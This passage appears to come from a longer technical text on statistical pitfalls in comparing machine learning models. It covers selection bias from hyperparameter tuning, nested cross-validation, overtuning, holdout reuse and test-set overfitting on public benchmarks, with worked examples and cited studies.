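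The errors won't be independent, because all 50 models label the same examples and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of any two settings. We can then split the error in each score into a part that all 50 share and a part of its own with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The shared part moves all the scores up or down together, so it can't help one setting overtake another. The expected selection bias from $K$ settings is

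$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;E_K,$$

where $E_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws. With $\rho = 0.75$ the square root is one half, so the bias is 1.4 points.

Now the developer compares the winner with an untuned baseline on the same 1,000 examples. The baseline is also exactly 80% accurate, and its score has the same correlation of 0.75 with the others. A paired test at the 5% level then works out as follows:

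1. Two such models disagree on 8% of the examples, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.08/1000}$, or 0.89 points. A lead is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.89 = 1.75 points.
2. The winner's lead over the baseline averages 1.4 points, all of it selection bias.
3. The lead varies between development sets with a standard deviation of about 0.70 points, mostly because of luck in the baseline's score.
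4. The cut-off is therefore only about 0.47 standard deviations above the average lead, and the winner's lead exceeds it about 32% of the time.

If the developer had picked one setting in advance, the test would have found it significantly better only 2.5% of the time. (The other half of the 5% is for cases where the baseline looks better.)

The 32% doesn't depend on $\rho$. A higher correlation reduces the selection bias, but it reduces the standard error and the spread of the lead by the same factor. More data don't help either. With 100,000 examples the bias falls to 0.14 points, and the test is ten times as sensitive. The false-positive rate depends only on how many settings the developer tried:

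| Settings tried | Bias with independent errors (points) | Bias with correlation 0.75 (points) | Chance that the winner is significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 9% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 14% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 32% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 49% |

Real searches usually have less bias than this because the settings aren't all equally good. A setting that is ten points worse than the best will almost never win by luck, so it adds little to the bias. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the bias in their own automated model-search program by logging the score of every model it tried. The bias grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what the common formula $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ gives by treating the errors as independent. They attribute the difference to the candidates' shared test examples. If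 all the candidates were equally good, the correlation in the formula above would have to be about 0.94 to produce a reduction that large.

### Why the fold corrections don't help

In a cross-validation test, selection bias raises the average fold difference $\bar d$, the numerator of the $t$ statistic. Nadeau and Bengio's correction increases the standard error in the denominator to account for overlapping training sets. It still assumes that $\bar d$ averages zero when the two procedures are equally good, which isn't true after tuning on the same examples.

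Suppose the developer chooses among the 50 settings by ten-fold cross-validation on the 1,000 examples and applies the corrected t-test to the winner's fold differences. If errors depend only on the test example, the corrected test is strict for a single run of cross-validation. It would find a setting picked in advance significantly better only about 0.5% of the time, but the winner of the 50 about 7% of the time. Repeating cross-validation ten times makes the test less strict, and the two rates rise to about 2% and 25%.

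New random folds don't remove the bias, because the winning setting suits these 1,000 examples however one divides them. The SHARP test doesn't remove it either if the developer tuned on all the data beforehand. The developer then used both halves to choose the setting, so both will tend to show the false lead, and the gap between them won't reveal it.

Correcting for the number of settings addresses the problem. Dividing the 5% level by 50 raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.29 standard errors, so the winner would need a lead of 2.9 points instead of 1.75. This makes small real improvements harder to detect, and the correction only works if the developer counts every setting that anyone tried, including those from abandoned experiments.

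### Two early demonstrations

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how large the bias can be in small medical studies. They generated at least 1,000 artificial data sets, each with two classes of 20 samples and 6,000 gene measurements per sample. The genes had the same distribution in both classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%.

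A classifier was tuned by cross-validation on each data set of pure noise, and the error of the best setting was recorded. This error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, a method that assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average. It averaged 41.7% for a support vector machine, which separates the classes with the widest possible margin. On more than a fifth of the data sets, the estimate was over 20 points too low. A researcher with one of those data sets could have reported a promising diagnostic test.

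Varma and Simon also explained why this happens with any kind of cross-validation. Suppose all $K$ settings have the same true error and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that the lowest estimate is below the true error is then

$$1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^K,$$

which is 99.9% for ten settings. This assumes independent estimates, so the chance is lower for settings with similar predictions.

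Four years later, Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested the more innocent-looking practice of choosing the hyperparameters once, in a preliminary study on all the data, and then running cross-validation with those settings fixed. They compared this with repeating the search inside each fold, using kernel ridge regression, a flexible classifier with only two hyperparameters, on 13 standard data sets. Using the preliminary study gave a lower error on all 13, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The gap was largest on a breast cancer data set, where the error was 26.3% instead of 27.5%. On that data set, the three classifiers in their study differed by only about 0.2 points when they repeated the search inside each fold.

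A second practice produced a spurious significant result. Many papers had used 100 fixed train-test splits of each data set, tuned on the first five, and applied the median of the five chosen settings to all 100. With proper tuning, the three classifiers performed about equally, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08 across the 13 data sets. When Cawley and Talbot used the median settings for kernel ridge regression only, its average rank was 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, and it was significantly better by the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

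Only part of this advantage comes from test examples that were also used for tuning. Cawley and Talbot repeated the experiment on artificial data with separate training and test sets, and the shortcut still gave lower errors. The median of five tuning runs is steadier than the result of one run, so it avoids some unlucky choices. But a user with one data set would have only one tuning run, so the shortcut measures the error of a procedure that they could not use in practice.

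### Equal and unequal tuning budgets

The 32% false-positive rate came from tuning only one of the two methods. An obvious remedy is to try 50 settings for each. If their scores are equally noisy, both best scores have the same selection bias on average, so it cancels in the difference.

If tuning inflates the scores of two models by different amounts, part of the selection bias remains when they are compared. Suppose A is a neural network whose predictions change a lot from one setting to the next, so the scores of its 50 settings have a correlation of 0.75 with each other. The hyperparameters of B hardly affect its predictions, so its scores have a correlation of 0.95. A's selection bias is 1.4 points and B's is 0.6, which gives A a false lead of 0.8 points on the same 1,000 examples. If the score of any A setting has a correlation of 0.75 with that of any B setting, a test at the 5% level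 will find A significantly better about 7% of the time, and B almost never.

Cawley and Talbot saw this kind of imbalance even when they used the median shortcut for all three classifiers. The shortcut helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than a Gaussian process classifier on five of the 13 data sets, and never significantly less. They then made the tuning of kernel ridge regression noisier by averaging each setting's score over fewer random splits. With five or fewer splits, kernel ridge regression did badly under proper tuning but not under the shortcut, so the shortcut helped most when the tuning was least reliable.

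The imbalance can be small when the methods are similar. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tuned eight models on each of five image and language benchmarks, trying 30 random hyperparameter settings for each model. The rankings barely changed even when the search used the test data. All the models on a benchmark were neural networks with nearly the same hyperparameters, so the bias should nearly cancel.

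Programs given the same time limit can also use different amounts of time. Zhang and Zhao compared their program with two established ones on 513 data sets, with a limit of 60 seconds each. Their program won on 57.1% of the data sets, with a p-value of about $10^{-45}$. But it checked the time only before starting to train a model, so it used a median of 120 seconds, against 62 and 70 for the others. It also reported its best test score, while the others chose their models using training data.

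They then reran part of the comparison with enforced deadlines, equal shares of the machine and selection on separate validation data. On those data sets, their program's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, about what one would expect of an average program among three, and it was no longer significantly different from either competitor. Their program's method of selecting models accounted for 4.8 points of the fall, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest. The extra time had let their program try more candidates, which gave it more chances of a lucky score but also helped it find models that really were better.

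### When tuning makes the model worse

Selection bias makes the winner's score too high, but the winner may still be the best setting available. A separate problem is that a long search can replace a good setting with a worse one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and define it by following the search over time. After $t$ trials, let $\lambda_t^*$ be the leading setting, the one with the lowest validation error so far, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be the true error of the model trained with setting $\lambda$. The overtuning after $T$ trials is

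$$\text{test}(\lambda_T^*) - \min_{t \le T}\,\text{test}(\lambda_t^*),$$

which is how much worse the final leader is than the best of the earlier leaders. To compare searches, they divide this by the largest improvement that any leader made over the first setting tried.

Suppose the blood-cell laboratory's first setting has a true error of 20%, a later leader has 16%, and the final leader has 17%. The overtuning is one point, and the relative overtuning is 1/4 because the search lost one point of a four-point improvement. If the final leader had a true error of 21%, the relative overtuning would be 5/4, and the laboratory would have had a lower true error if it had stopped after the first trial. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

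About 60% of the runs in seven public collections of tuning experiments had no relative overtuning. About 10% had severe overtuning, meaning the search ended with a setting worse than the first one tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in others more than 15% of the runs had severe overtuning.

The 10% figure excludes the roughly 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the first setting by at least 0.001 on a metric such as accuracy. Severe overtuning therefore affected about 6% of all runs. Adding the excluded runs, which also gained almost nothing, brings the share of searches that finished practically level with their first setting or worse to about 45%.

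The measure also has a selection bias, but in the opposite direction. The true errors are unknown, so Schneider and colleagues estimated them on a separate test set. The lowest of several noisy test errors tends to underestimate the true error, so the final leader looks worse by comparison. Some of the mild overtuning they found is probably due to this noise.

They also analyzed which conditions make overtuning more likely, using 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. Five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds of overtuning by about 38% compared with a single validation split. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 reduced them by about 47%. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a penalized linear model. Longer searches increased the odds, but the effect leveled off after roughly three quarters of the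 500 settings.

Cawley and Talbot had already found that extra hyperparameters can make a model worse. They tuned kernel ridge regression with a single scale for all the inputs, and again with a separate scale for each input. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. On a heart disease data set, the version with separate scales had a better cross-validation score but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version. Across all 13 data sets, the version with separate scales was significantly better on only one and significantly worse on most of the others.

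### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes selection bias by repeating the search inside each training set. For the laboratory's 300 cells, with ten outer folds, five inner folds and 50 settings, it works like this:

1. Set aside one outer fold of 30 cells.
2. Divide the other 270 cells into five inner folds and score all 50 settings by cross-validation on them.
3. Train a model with the best setting on all 270 cells.
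4. Test that model on the 30 cells.
5. Repeat for the other nine outer folds and average the ten results.

Other choices that use the labels, such as which measurements to include, belong in step 2. The 30 cells are not used to choose the setting tested on them, so a lucky inner score gives the model no advantage on them. If all 50 settings are equally good, the chosen setting does no better on the outer fold than any other.

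The result describes the whole procedure of searching and then training on 270 cells. The search may choose a different setting in each of the ten outer folds, so the average score doesn't belong to any one setting. To get a model to use, the laboratory runs the search once more on all 300 cells. It shouldn't pick the setting that did best in the outer folds, because that would be another selection and would need its own correction.

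The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the computation it requires. Baygin and colleagues give the number of training runs as $K_o(K_i|\Lambda|+1)$ for $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $|\Lambda|$ settings, so the laboratory needs 10 × (5 × 50 + 1) = 2,510 runs for each procedure. They add that nested cross-validation offers little benefit when the analyst has fixed everything in advance and has a large untouched test set.

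In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation removed most of the bias. On pure noise, its average error estimate for shrunken centroids was 54.2%, against a true error of 50%. On data with ten useful genes, its estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both gaps to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That may explain the second gap but not the first, because every classifier has a true error of 50% on noise, whatever its training set size. A more likely cause of the first gap is that leaving out a sample moves its class average slightly away from it, so the classifier is slightly more likely to misclassify that sample.

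*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the statistician M. Stone had described nested cross-validation before 2006, as "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". A later simulation study, *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, also used pure noise and varied the sample size. Nested cross-validation and a separate test set both gave chance-level results at every size. Only the methods that mixed training and test data overestimated performance.

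#### Testing the outer folds

To compare two procedures, the laboratory runs nested cross-validation for both with the same outer folds and subtracts the outer scores. It can then use these ten fold differences, without the inner scores, in the corrected t-test, with 270 training cells and 30 test cells as before. The laboratory's earlier result ($t$ = 1.98, p = 0.08) is valid for tuned procedures only if its fold differences were computed this way.

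Nested cross-validation doesn't remove the dependence between folds, because the outer training sets still overlap. A search can also make a procedure less stable, since a small change in the training data may lead it to select different hyperparameters. Nesting doesn't make the pooled confidence interval valid either, as the comparison of two Lassos showed.

Nested cross-validation also can't make an unequal comparison fair. If the laboratory searches 50 settings for A and runs B with its default settings, the outer folds will correctly measure the advantage of tuned A over untuned B. But much of that advantage may come from the search, and B might catch up if the laboratory tuned it as carefully, so a reader could still wrongly conclude that A is the better algorithm.

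### Choosing measurements before the split

Choosing which measurements to use can cause far more selection bias than choosing a few settings, because there are so many more candidates. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, audited models that detect Parkinson's disease from blood for this bias. Their data set had 22,277 gene measurements for each of 59 people, 40 of whom were patients.

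They ranked the measurements by how strongly each differed between patients and healthy people, kept the top 50, and trained a penalized logistic regression on those. In one version they ranked the measurements on all 59 people before cross-validation, and in the other they repeated the ranking inside each training fold. Both versions used the same folds and model. The average AUC was 0.998 when they ranked before the split and 0.711 when they ranked inside the folds. The difference was 0.287, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.096 to 0.477 from the corrected t-test. With a random forest, the corresponding AUCs were 0.963 and 0.747.

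Near-perfect scores are easy to get this way. Even if no gene had anything to do with the disease, about 50 of the 22,277 measurements should differ between the groups by chance with a p-value below roughly 0.002. Data from the test patients help to select those 50, so the same chance differences are present in the test folds.

Ranking the measurements by how much they vary between people, without using the diagnoses, did not inflate the AUC, which was 0.502 with ranking before the split and 0.518 with ranking inside the folds. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that a selection step outside the training fold must not use the diagnoses. Ranking by diagnosis inside the folds raised this model's AUC from chance level to between 0.71 and 0.80. The exact size of the inflation from using diagnoses outside the training fold is uncertain because the evidence comes from one small data set with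 19 healthy people, but the mechanism would apply to any study with thousands of measurements and few patients.

### New splits for every setting

Most tuning software scores all settings on the same splits, which applies the pairing principle to tuning. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) showed that drawing a new random split for each setting can work better.

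With one fixed validation set, the scores of similar settings rise and fall together. If that set happens to be unfavorable to the region of good settings, all of them will score badly and a worse region will win. With a new split for each setting, the scores vary more independently, so at least one good setting will probably score well, but the comparison between any two settings becomes noisier. According to their theory, reshuffling helps when many settings are almost equally good and the noise is not too strongly correlated between them, and hurts when the best setting stands out clearly.

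The theory also predicts which kinds of validation reshuffling can help. With a single split that holds out 20% of the data, reshuffling reduces the correlation between two settings' errors to a fifth of its former value. With K-fold cross-validation it makes almost no difference, because each setting is tested once on every example, however the folds are drawn.

Nagler and colleagues tested this on tables of 500 to 5,000 examples with four learning algorithms and 500 random settings per search. When they tuned for AUC, a single reshuffled split produced final models about as good as those from ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs. Reshuffling gave little benefit with cross-validation, as the theory predicts. When they tuned for log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, reshuffling usually made the final models worse on small data sets.

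Schneider and colleagues later measured the effect of reshuffling on overtuning in the same experiments. Overall, across metrics and types of split, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning. For AUC with a single split, it reduced the odds of overtuning by about 23% and brought the final setting about 0.6 AUC points closer to the best one in the search, but the gap between the winner's validation and test scores grew by 5.5 points.

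The formula for selection bias helps explain how reshuffling can lead to a better choice but a more inflated score. Suppose each of the 50 settings gets its own random 1,000 of 5,000 examples. The correlation between the settings' scores falls from 0.75 to 0.15, and the expected bias rises from 1.4 points to 2.6. Anyone who reshuffles should therefore be especially careful not to use the winner's score in a statistical test.

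### Part of the procedure, or a bias to remove?

Eve and colleagues treat tuning as part of the learning procedure, so any optimism it causes counts toward the procedure's performance and is not "a bias to be removed". Cawley and Talbot, who take a similar position, found that differences due to tuning were often as large as those between algorithms. They concluded that researchers should compare combinations of an algorithm and a tuning method, running a new search in every split.

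Others treat the winner's inflated score as an error in measuring one finished model, and remove it with fresh data. Varma and Simon call this error "parameter selection bias" and list two remedies, a large independent data set and nested cross-validation. In Zhang and Zhao's corrected protocol, their program selects a model on validation data, retrains it, and scores it once on the test set.

The first position holds only if the search stays within the training portion. Both sides therefore agree that a score used to choose a setting is not evidence that the setting is good, and that the final comparison needs examples that played no part in the choice. With either method, the developer in the first example would no longer have a 32% chance of a false success.

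Repeating the search in every split evaluates the learning procedure, including searches that yield poor hyperparameters, so it suits the junk-mail company. Testing on fresh data evaluates one tuned model. That is enough for the maker of the blood-cell instrument, but it can't show whether a new search would have found an equally good model.

The choice between nested cross-validation and a separate test set also depends on the amount of data. A held-out set of 100 cells would be too small to confirm the laboratory's four-point lead, so nested cross-validation, which tests on all 300, is the better choice if the laboratory has enough computing time for the training runs. With 100,000 labeled cells, a separate test set is simpler and requires less computation.

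A hyperparameter search can be repeated inside each fold only if it was automated. Cawley and Talbot note that researchers often tune interactively in a preliminary study, looking at results and deciding what to try next. Nobody can rerun those decisions inside each fold as if the researcher had never seen the other folds. Once a person has made choices based on the whole data set, only new data can give an unbiased result.

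## When development data and held-out data disagree

Many developers keep fresh data for the final comparison. Often, model A beats model B significantly on the development folds, but its lead on the held-out data is smaller and no longer significant. Suppose the blood-cell laboratory labels 1,600 new cells. It uses 800 to develop A and compare it with B by cross-validation, and saves the other 800 for one final test.

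| | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead | p-value (McNemar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 development cells, all folds together | 42 | 22 | 2.5 points | 0.02 |
| 800 held-out cells | 36 | 28 | 1.0 point | 0.38 |

The improvement may not be real. If the laboratory chose A from many settings because it scored well on the development cells, some or all of the 2.5 points is selection bias. But A's gain may also be real and smaller than 2.5 points, or the held-out set may be too small to detect any plausible gain. The two sets may also contain different kinds of cells, for instance because the held-out ones come from another hospital. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the p-values can't distinguish between them.

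### A real gain that usually fails to replicate

Suppose there was no selection and no difference between the two sets. The laboratory fixed A and B in advance, both sets are random samples from the same population, and A really is one point more accurate. The models disagree on 8% of cells, so the standard error of A's lead is $\sqrt{0.08/800}$, or one point, on each set. The true gain therefore equals one standard error, and the two tests work out as follows:

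1. The development lead varies around one point with a standard deviation of one point. It is significant if it exceeds 1.96 points, which happens about 17% of the time.
2. The leads that exceed the cut-off are the lucky ones. With $\varphi$ for the height of the normal curve and $\Phi$ for the area to its left, their average is

$$1+\frac{\varphi(0.96)}{1-\Phi(0.96)} = 1+\frac{0.252}{0.169} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

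3. The held-out cells are a separate sample, so the lead on them still averages one point, and it is significant about 17% of the time.

Out of 1,000 laboratories in this position, about 169 would get a significant development result. Only about 28 of those would confirm it on held-out data, and the other 140 or so would see the disagreement in the table. About 140 more would get the reverse, with a significant result on the held-out data only. Most of them would never find out, because they would have dropped A after the development test.

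Statisticians call the overstatement in the second step the exaggeration ratio. It doesn't require any tuning, because it comes from paying attention to a result only when it exceeds a cut-off. It shrinks as the test gains power:

| True gain, in standard errors | Chance of a significant result on each set | Average overstatement after a significant development result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times |
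| 2 | 52% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 85% | 1.1 times |

An exaggerated lead can also result in a held-out test that is too small. Suppose the laboratory assumes that the true gain is the 2.5 points it observed. The sample-size formula then gives about 1,000 new cells for 80% power. If the true gain is one point, a test on 1,000 cells will detect it only about 20% of the time, and the laboratory would need about 6,300 cells for 80% power.

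A result that only just reaches significance is hard to repeat, even when the measured lead is not exaggerated. If the true lead equals the measured one, a second set of the same size gives a significant result 50% of the time after a p-value of 0.05, 73% after 0.01 and 91% after 0.001. Oh also notes that marginal p-values have a low probability of replication, citing a 2024 paper by Berrar.

### How much evidence a non-significant result is

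If A has no advantage, the held-out test will fail to find it significantly better 97.5% of the time. If A has a true gain of one standard error, the test will still fail 83% of the time. These rates are so close that a failure hardly helps us choose between the two possibilities. If we thought them equally likely before the test, we should afterward put the chance of no gain at 54%. With 6,300 held-out cells, the test would miss a one-point gain only 20% of the time, and the same failure would raise the chance of no gain to 83%.

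The held-out set is often much smaller than the development set, which makes the problem worse. A team with 1,000 examples might set aside one fold of 200 and cross-validate on the other 800. If its models disagree on 8% of examples and the true gain is two points, the development test detects the gain about half the time and the held-out test about one time in six. After a success in development, the held-out test will therefore most likely fail to confirm the gain, even though the gain is real.

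A significant result on one set and a non-significant one on the other also doesn't show that the two sets disagree. To test that, the laboratory should compare the leads directly. They differ by 1.5 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$, or 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 4.3 points, so chance alone can easily explain it.

#### Checking for selection and shift

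B's scores can help to separate selection from a shift between the sets. If the laboratory never tuned B, B's development score has no selection bias. Suppose B is right on 90% of the cells in both sets, while A falls from 92.5% to 91%. Selection, luck or both could explain this pattern. If instead B falls from 90% to 83% and A from 92.5% to 84%, the held-out cells are harder for both models, because chance would typically move B's score by only about 1.5 points. A's lead on the new kind of cell is then a different quantity from its lead on the old kind, so the two results don't contradict each other.

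A random split rules out a systematic shift between the development and held-out data, so this explanation matters mainly when the held-out data come from another place or a later time. The best check for selection effects is to rerun the search inside each fold by nested cross-validation and see how much of model A's lead remains.

#### What to report

The laboratory should report the held-out lead of one point with its 95% interval, −1 to 3 points. The interval includes both zero and the 2.5-point lead measured in development, so claiming "no improvement" would be as unjustified as claiming "a 2.5-point improvement". The laboratory should also report the development lead, the number of settings it tried before measuring that lead, and the smallest gain the held-out test could reliably detect, which is 2.8 points at 80% power.

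Pooling the two sets is reasonable if the laboratory chose A and B in advance and planned to pool. The pooled lead is 1.75 points, with a standard error of 0.7. If the laboratory pools only after a significant development result, the pooled lead will be too high on average, because the development half of the data exaggerates it.

If all leads were equally plausible beforehand, a one-standard-error lead for A on held-out data gives an 84% probability that A is better than B. A laboratory that has to pick one of two equally expensive classifiers should still pick A, though a journal reader who wants proof that A is better should wait for more cells.

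### What it costs to reuse a held-out set

After an inconclusive result, a laboratory will naturally want to improve A and test it again on the same 800 held-out cells. The cells become a less reliable test as they are reused, and how quickly this happens depends on how the laboratory chooses the models it tests.

The cheap case is a list of models fixed in advance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, start from a standard bound. For one fixed model, the chance that its accuracy on $n$ held-out examples misses its true accuracy by $\tau$ or more is at most $2e^{-2\tau^2 n}$. For $m$ fixed models, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most $m$ times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

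$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40\,m)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 held-out examples, $\tau$ is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the number of models, $m$, only through a logarithm. These values of $\tau$ are worst-case figures, and the usual 95% interval for a single model with 90% accuracy is only ±0.6 points.

In practice, developers look at each score before deciding what to try next, so the list isn't fixed. One can still count the models that they might have tried. If a developer learns only whether each model beat the current best, there are two possible second models, four possible third models, and so on. A series of 100 tests then belongs to a tree of about $2^{100}$ possible models, and the bound has to cover all of them:

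| How a developer chooses 100 models | Models that the bound must cover | Worst-case error with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | 100 | 2.0 points |
| After yes-or-no answers, at most five of them "yes" | About 1.3 billion | 3.5 points |
| After yes-or-no answers | About $10^{30}$ | 6.0 points |
| After exact scores | About $10^{396}$ | 21 points |

The developer runs 100 tests in every row, but the rows differ in how much information about the held-out set they use to choose the next model.

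#### A 63% accuracy score from pure noise

The errors in the lower rows can occur. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 20,000 examples, half for training and half held out. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept a measurement only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard error from zero in each. The analyst then built a classifier by adding up the 500 measurements most strongly correlated with the label, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation. Its accuracy on the held-out half was over 63%.

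A random measurement passes the check about 5% of the time, so about 500 of the 10,000 get through. In the held-out half, those 500 have an average correlation of about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015, in the direction the analyst expects. Alone, each would appear to be 50.6% accurate, a negligible error. But the errors all point the same way, so together they add up to a false signal of about 7.6, against random noise of $\sqrt{500}$, or 22.4. On the normal curve, that ratio of 0.34 corresponds to an accuracy of 63%.

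If the analyst had fixed 10,001 classifiers in advance, the worst-case error would have been 2.5 points, but a single classifier that used the earlier answers was off by 13 points. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation and the bootstrap wouldn't have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the measurements and to validate the classifier.

#### The reusable holdout

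Their remedy is a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a model and may inspect the training data freely, but never sees the held-out data.
2. The program computes the model's accuracy on both sets.
3. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the training accuracy.
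4. Otherwise it returns the held-out accuracy with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

An analyst whose models don't overfit learns only that the development and held-out scores roughly agree, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. When the scores disagree, noise added to the held-out score hides the influence of any single example. Dwork and colleagues took this idea from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's personal data.

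With a threshold of four points, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting in the noise experiment, but a reported accuracy can be off by up to about four points. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 measurements carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of the models overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, points out that the number of overfitting models Thresholdout tolerates grows only with the square of the set's size. The theorem's constants are also so large that guaranteeing an error below four points for 1,000 models, with a budget of ten overfitting models, takes more than 100 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the constants for direct use, and their simulations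 used 10,000 examples with much looser settings. The practical case for the method therefore rests more on the simulations than on the proof.

Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. When they do, their training and held-out accuracies always differ, so every question uses up some of the budget. But the proof allows any first guess in place of the training accuracy, so a laboratory could use the development score. The program would then return that score unless the development and held-out scores differed by more than the threshold.

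### What reuse did to real benchmarks

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years without such protection, and the worst-case theory predicts poor results. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They followed the original procedures for collecting and labeling images as closely as they could, and scored published models from about a decade of research on the new test sets.

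They split the change in a model's error into three parts. With $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ for the error on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ for the true error on the populations behind them,

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{luck in the new sample}}.$$

All the models were less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 images, so its sampling error is at most about one point, too small to explain the drop. Recent models lost the least, although adaptivity should have hurt them most, since their developers had the longest history of test scores to build on. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set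 corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

The order of the models barely changed, but some models with close scores swapped places. The ImageNet models in first and fourth place on the old set were 0.4 points apart, and they came third and first on the new one. A benchmark can therefore correctly rank models built over a decade without showing whether this year's best model is better than the runner-up.

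In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, published the same year, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied over one hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors there submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on one held-out set, while a second set, used once, decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

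One reason may be that the models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than one would expect. They proved that such similarity reduces overfitting, for the same reason that correlated scores reduce selection bias in a hyperparameter search. Developers also mostly keep whichever model scored best, and rarely add together hundreds of small held-out errors as the simulated analyst did.

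### Tuning on the test set

Those studies looked at published models and couldn't control how much anyone had tuned on the test data. Fregonara and colleagues did control it when they compared eight models on five benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they repeated a search of 30 random settings on 30 new data splits, training 36,000 networks in all. In every search they picked the best setting twice, once by validation score and once by test score. The difference in test accuracy between the two picks is the inflation from tuning on the test set.

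| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation (points) | Models that overtake a rival if only they tune on the test set | Models that overtake a rival if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 509 | 1.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 1.1 | 3 of 8 | 0 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.3 | 5 of 8 | 1 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 4 of 8 | 1 |
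| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 11,040 | 0.1 | 1 of 8 | 0 |

Picking settings on the test data inflated scores on every benchmark, and by more where the test set was small. In 35 of the 40 cases, the inflation was smaller than the usual variation between runs. The gain also didn't carry over to new data. On the CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues built, settings picked on the old test data averaged 86.12%, compared with 86.16% for settings picked on validation data.

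When all the models were tuned on the test set, only two pairs changed places, and the top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. The gaps within those pairs were 0.30 and 0.14 points, well within the noise. Tuning on the test set was harmful when only one model was tuned that way, as 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival when they alone had this advantage.

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) examined this unfair case in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*. They used 22 public leaderboards from the Therapeutics Data Commons collection, which rank models that predict how a drug behaves in the body, such as whether it damages the liver. Anyone can download the test sets. The researchers, many of whom work at the company Receptor.AI, entered their own models in two versions, one tuned by cross-validation on the training data and the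 other deliberately tuned on the test data.

The models not tuned on the test set reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards, and the test-tuned ones did so on 10, including five first places. On one leaderboard, for how fast liver enzymes clear a drug, the test-tuned model rose from 14th to first. These counts probably understate the gap somewhat, because Koleiev and colleagues trained three variants of each model and counted only the best leaderboard rank among them. That is a small selection on the test set, so it also improves the ranks of the models that weren't test-tuned.

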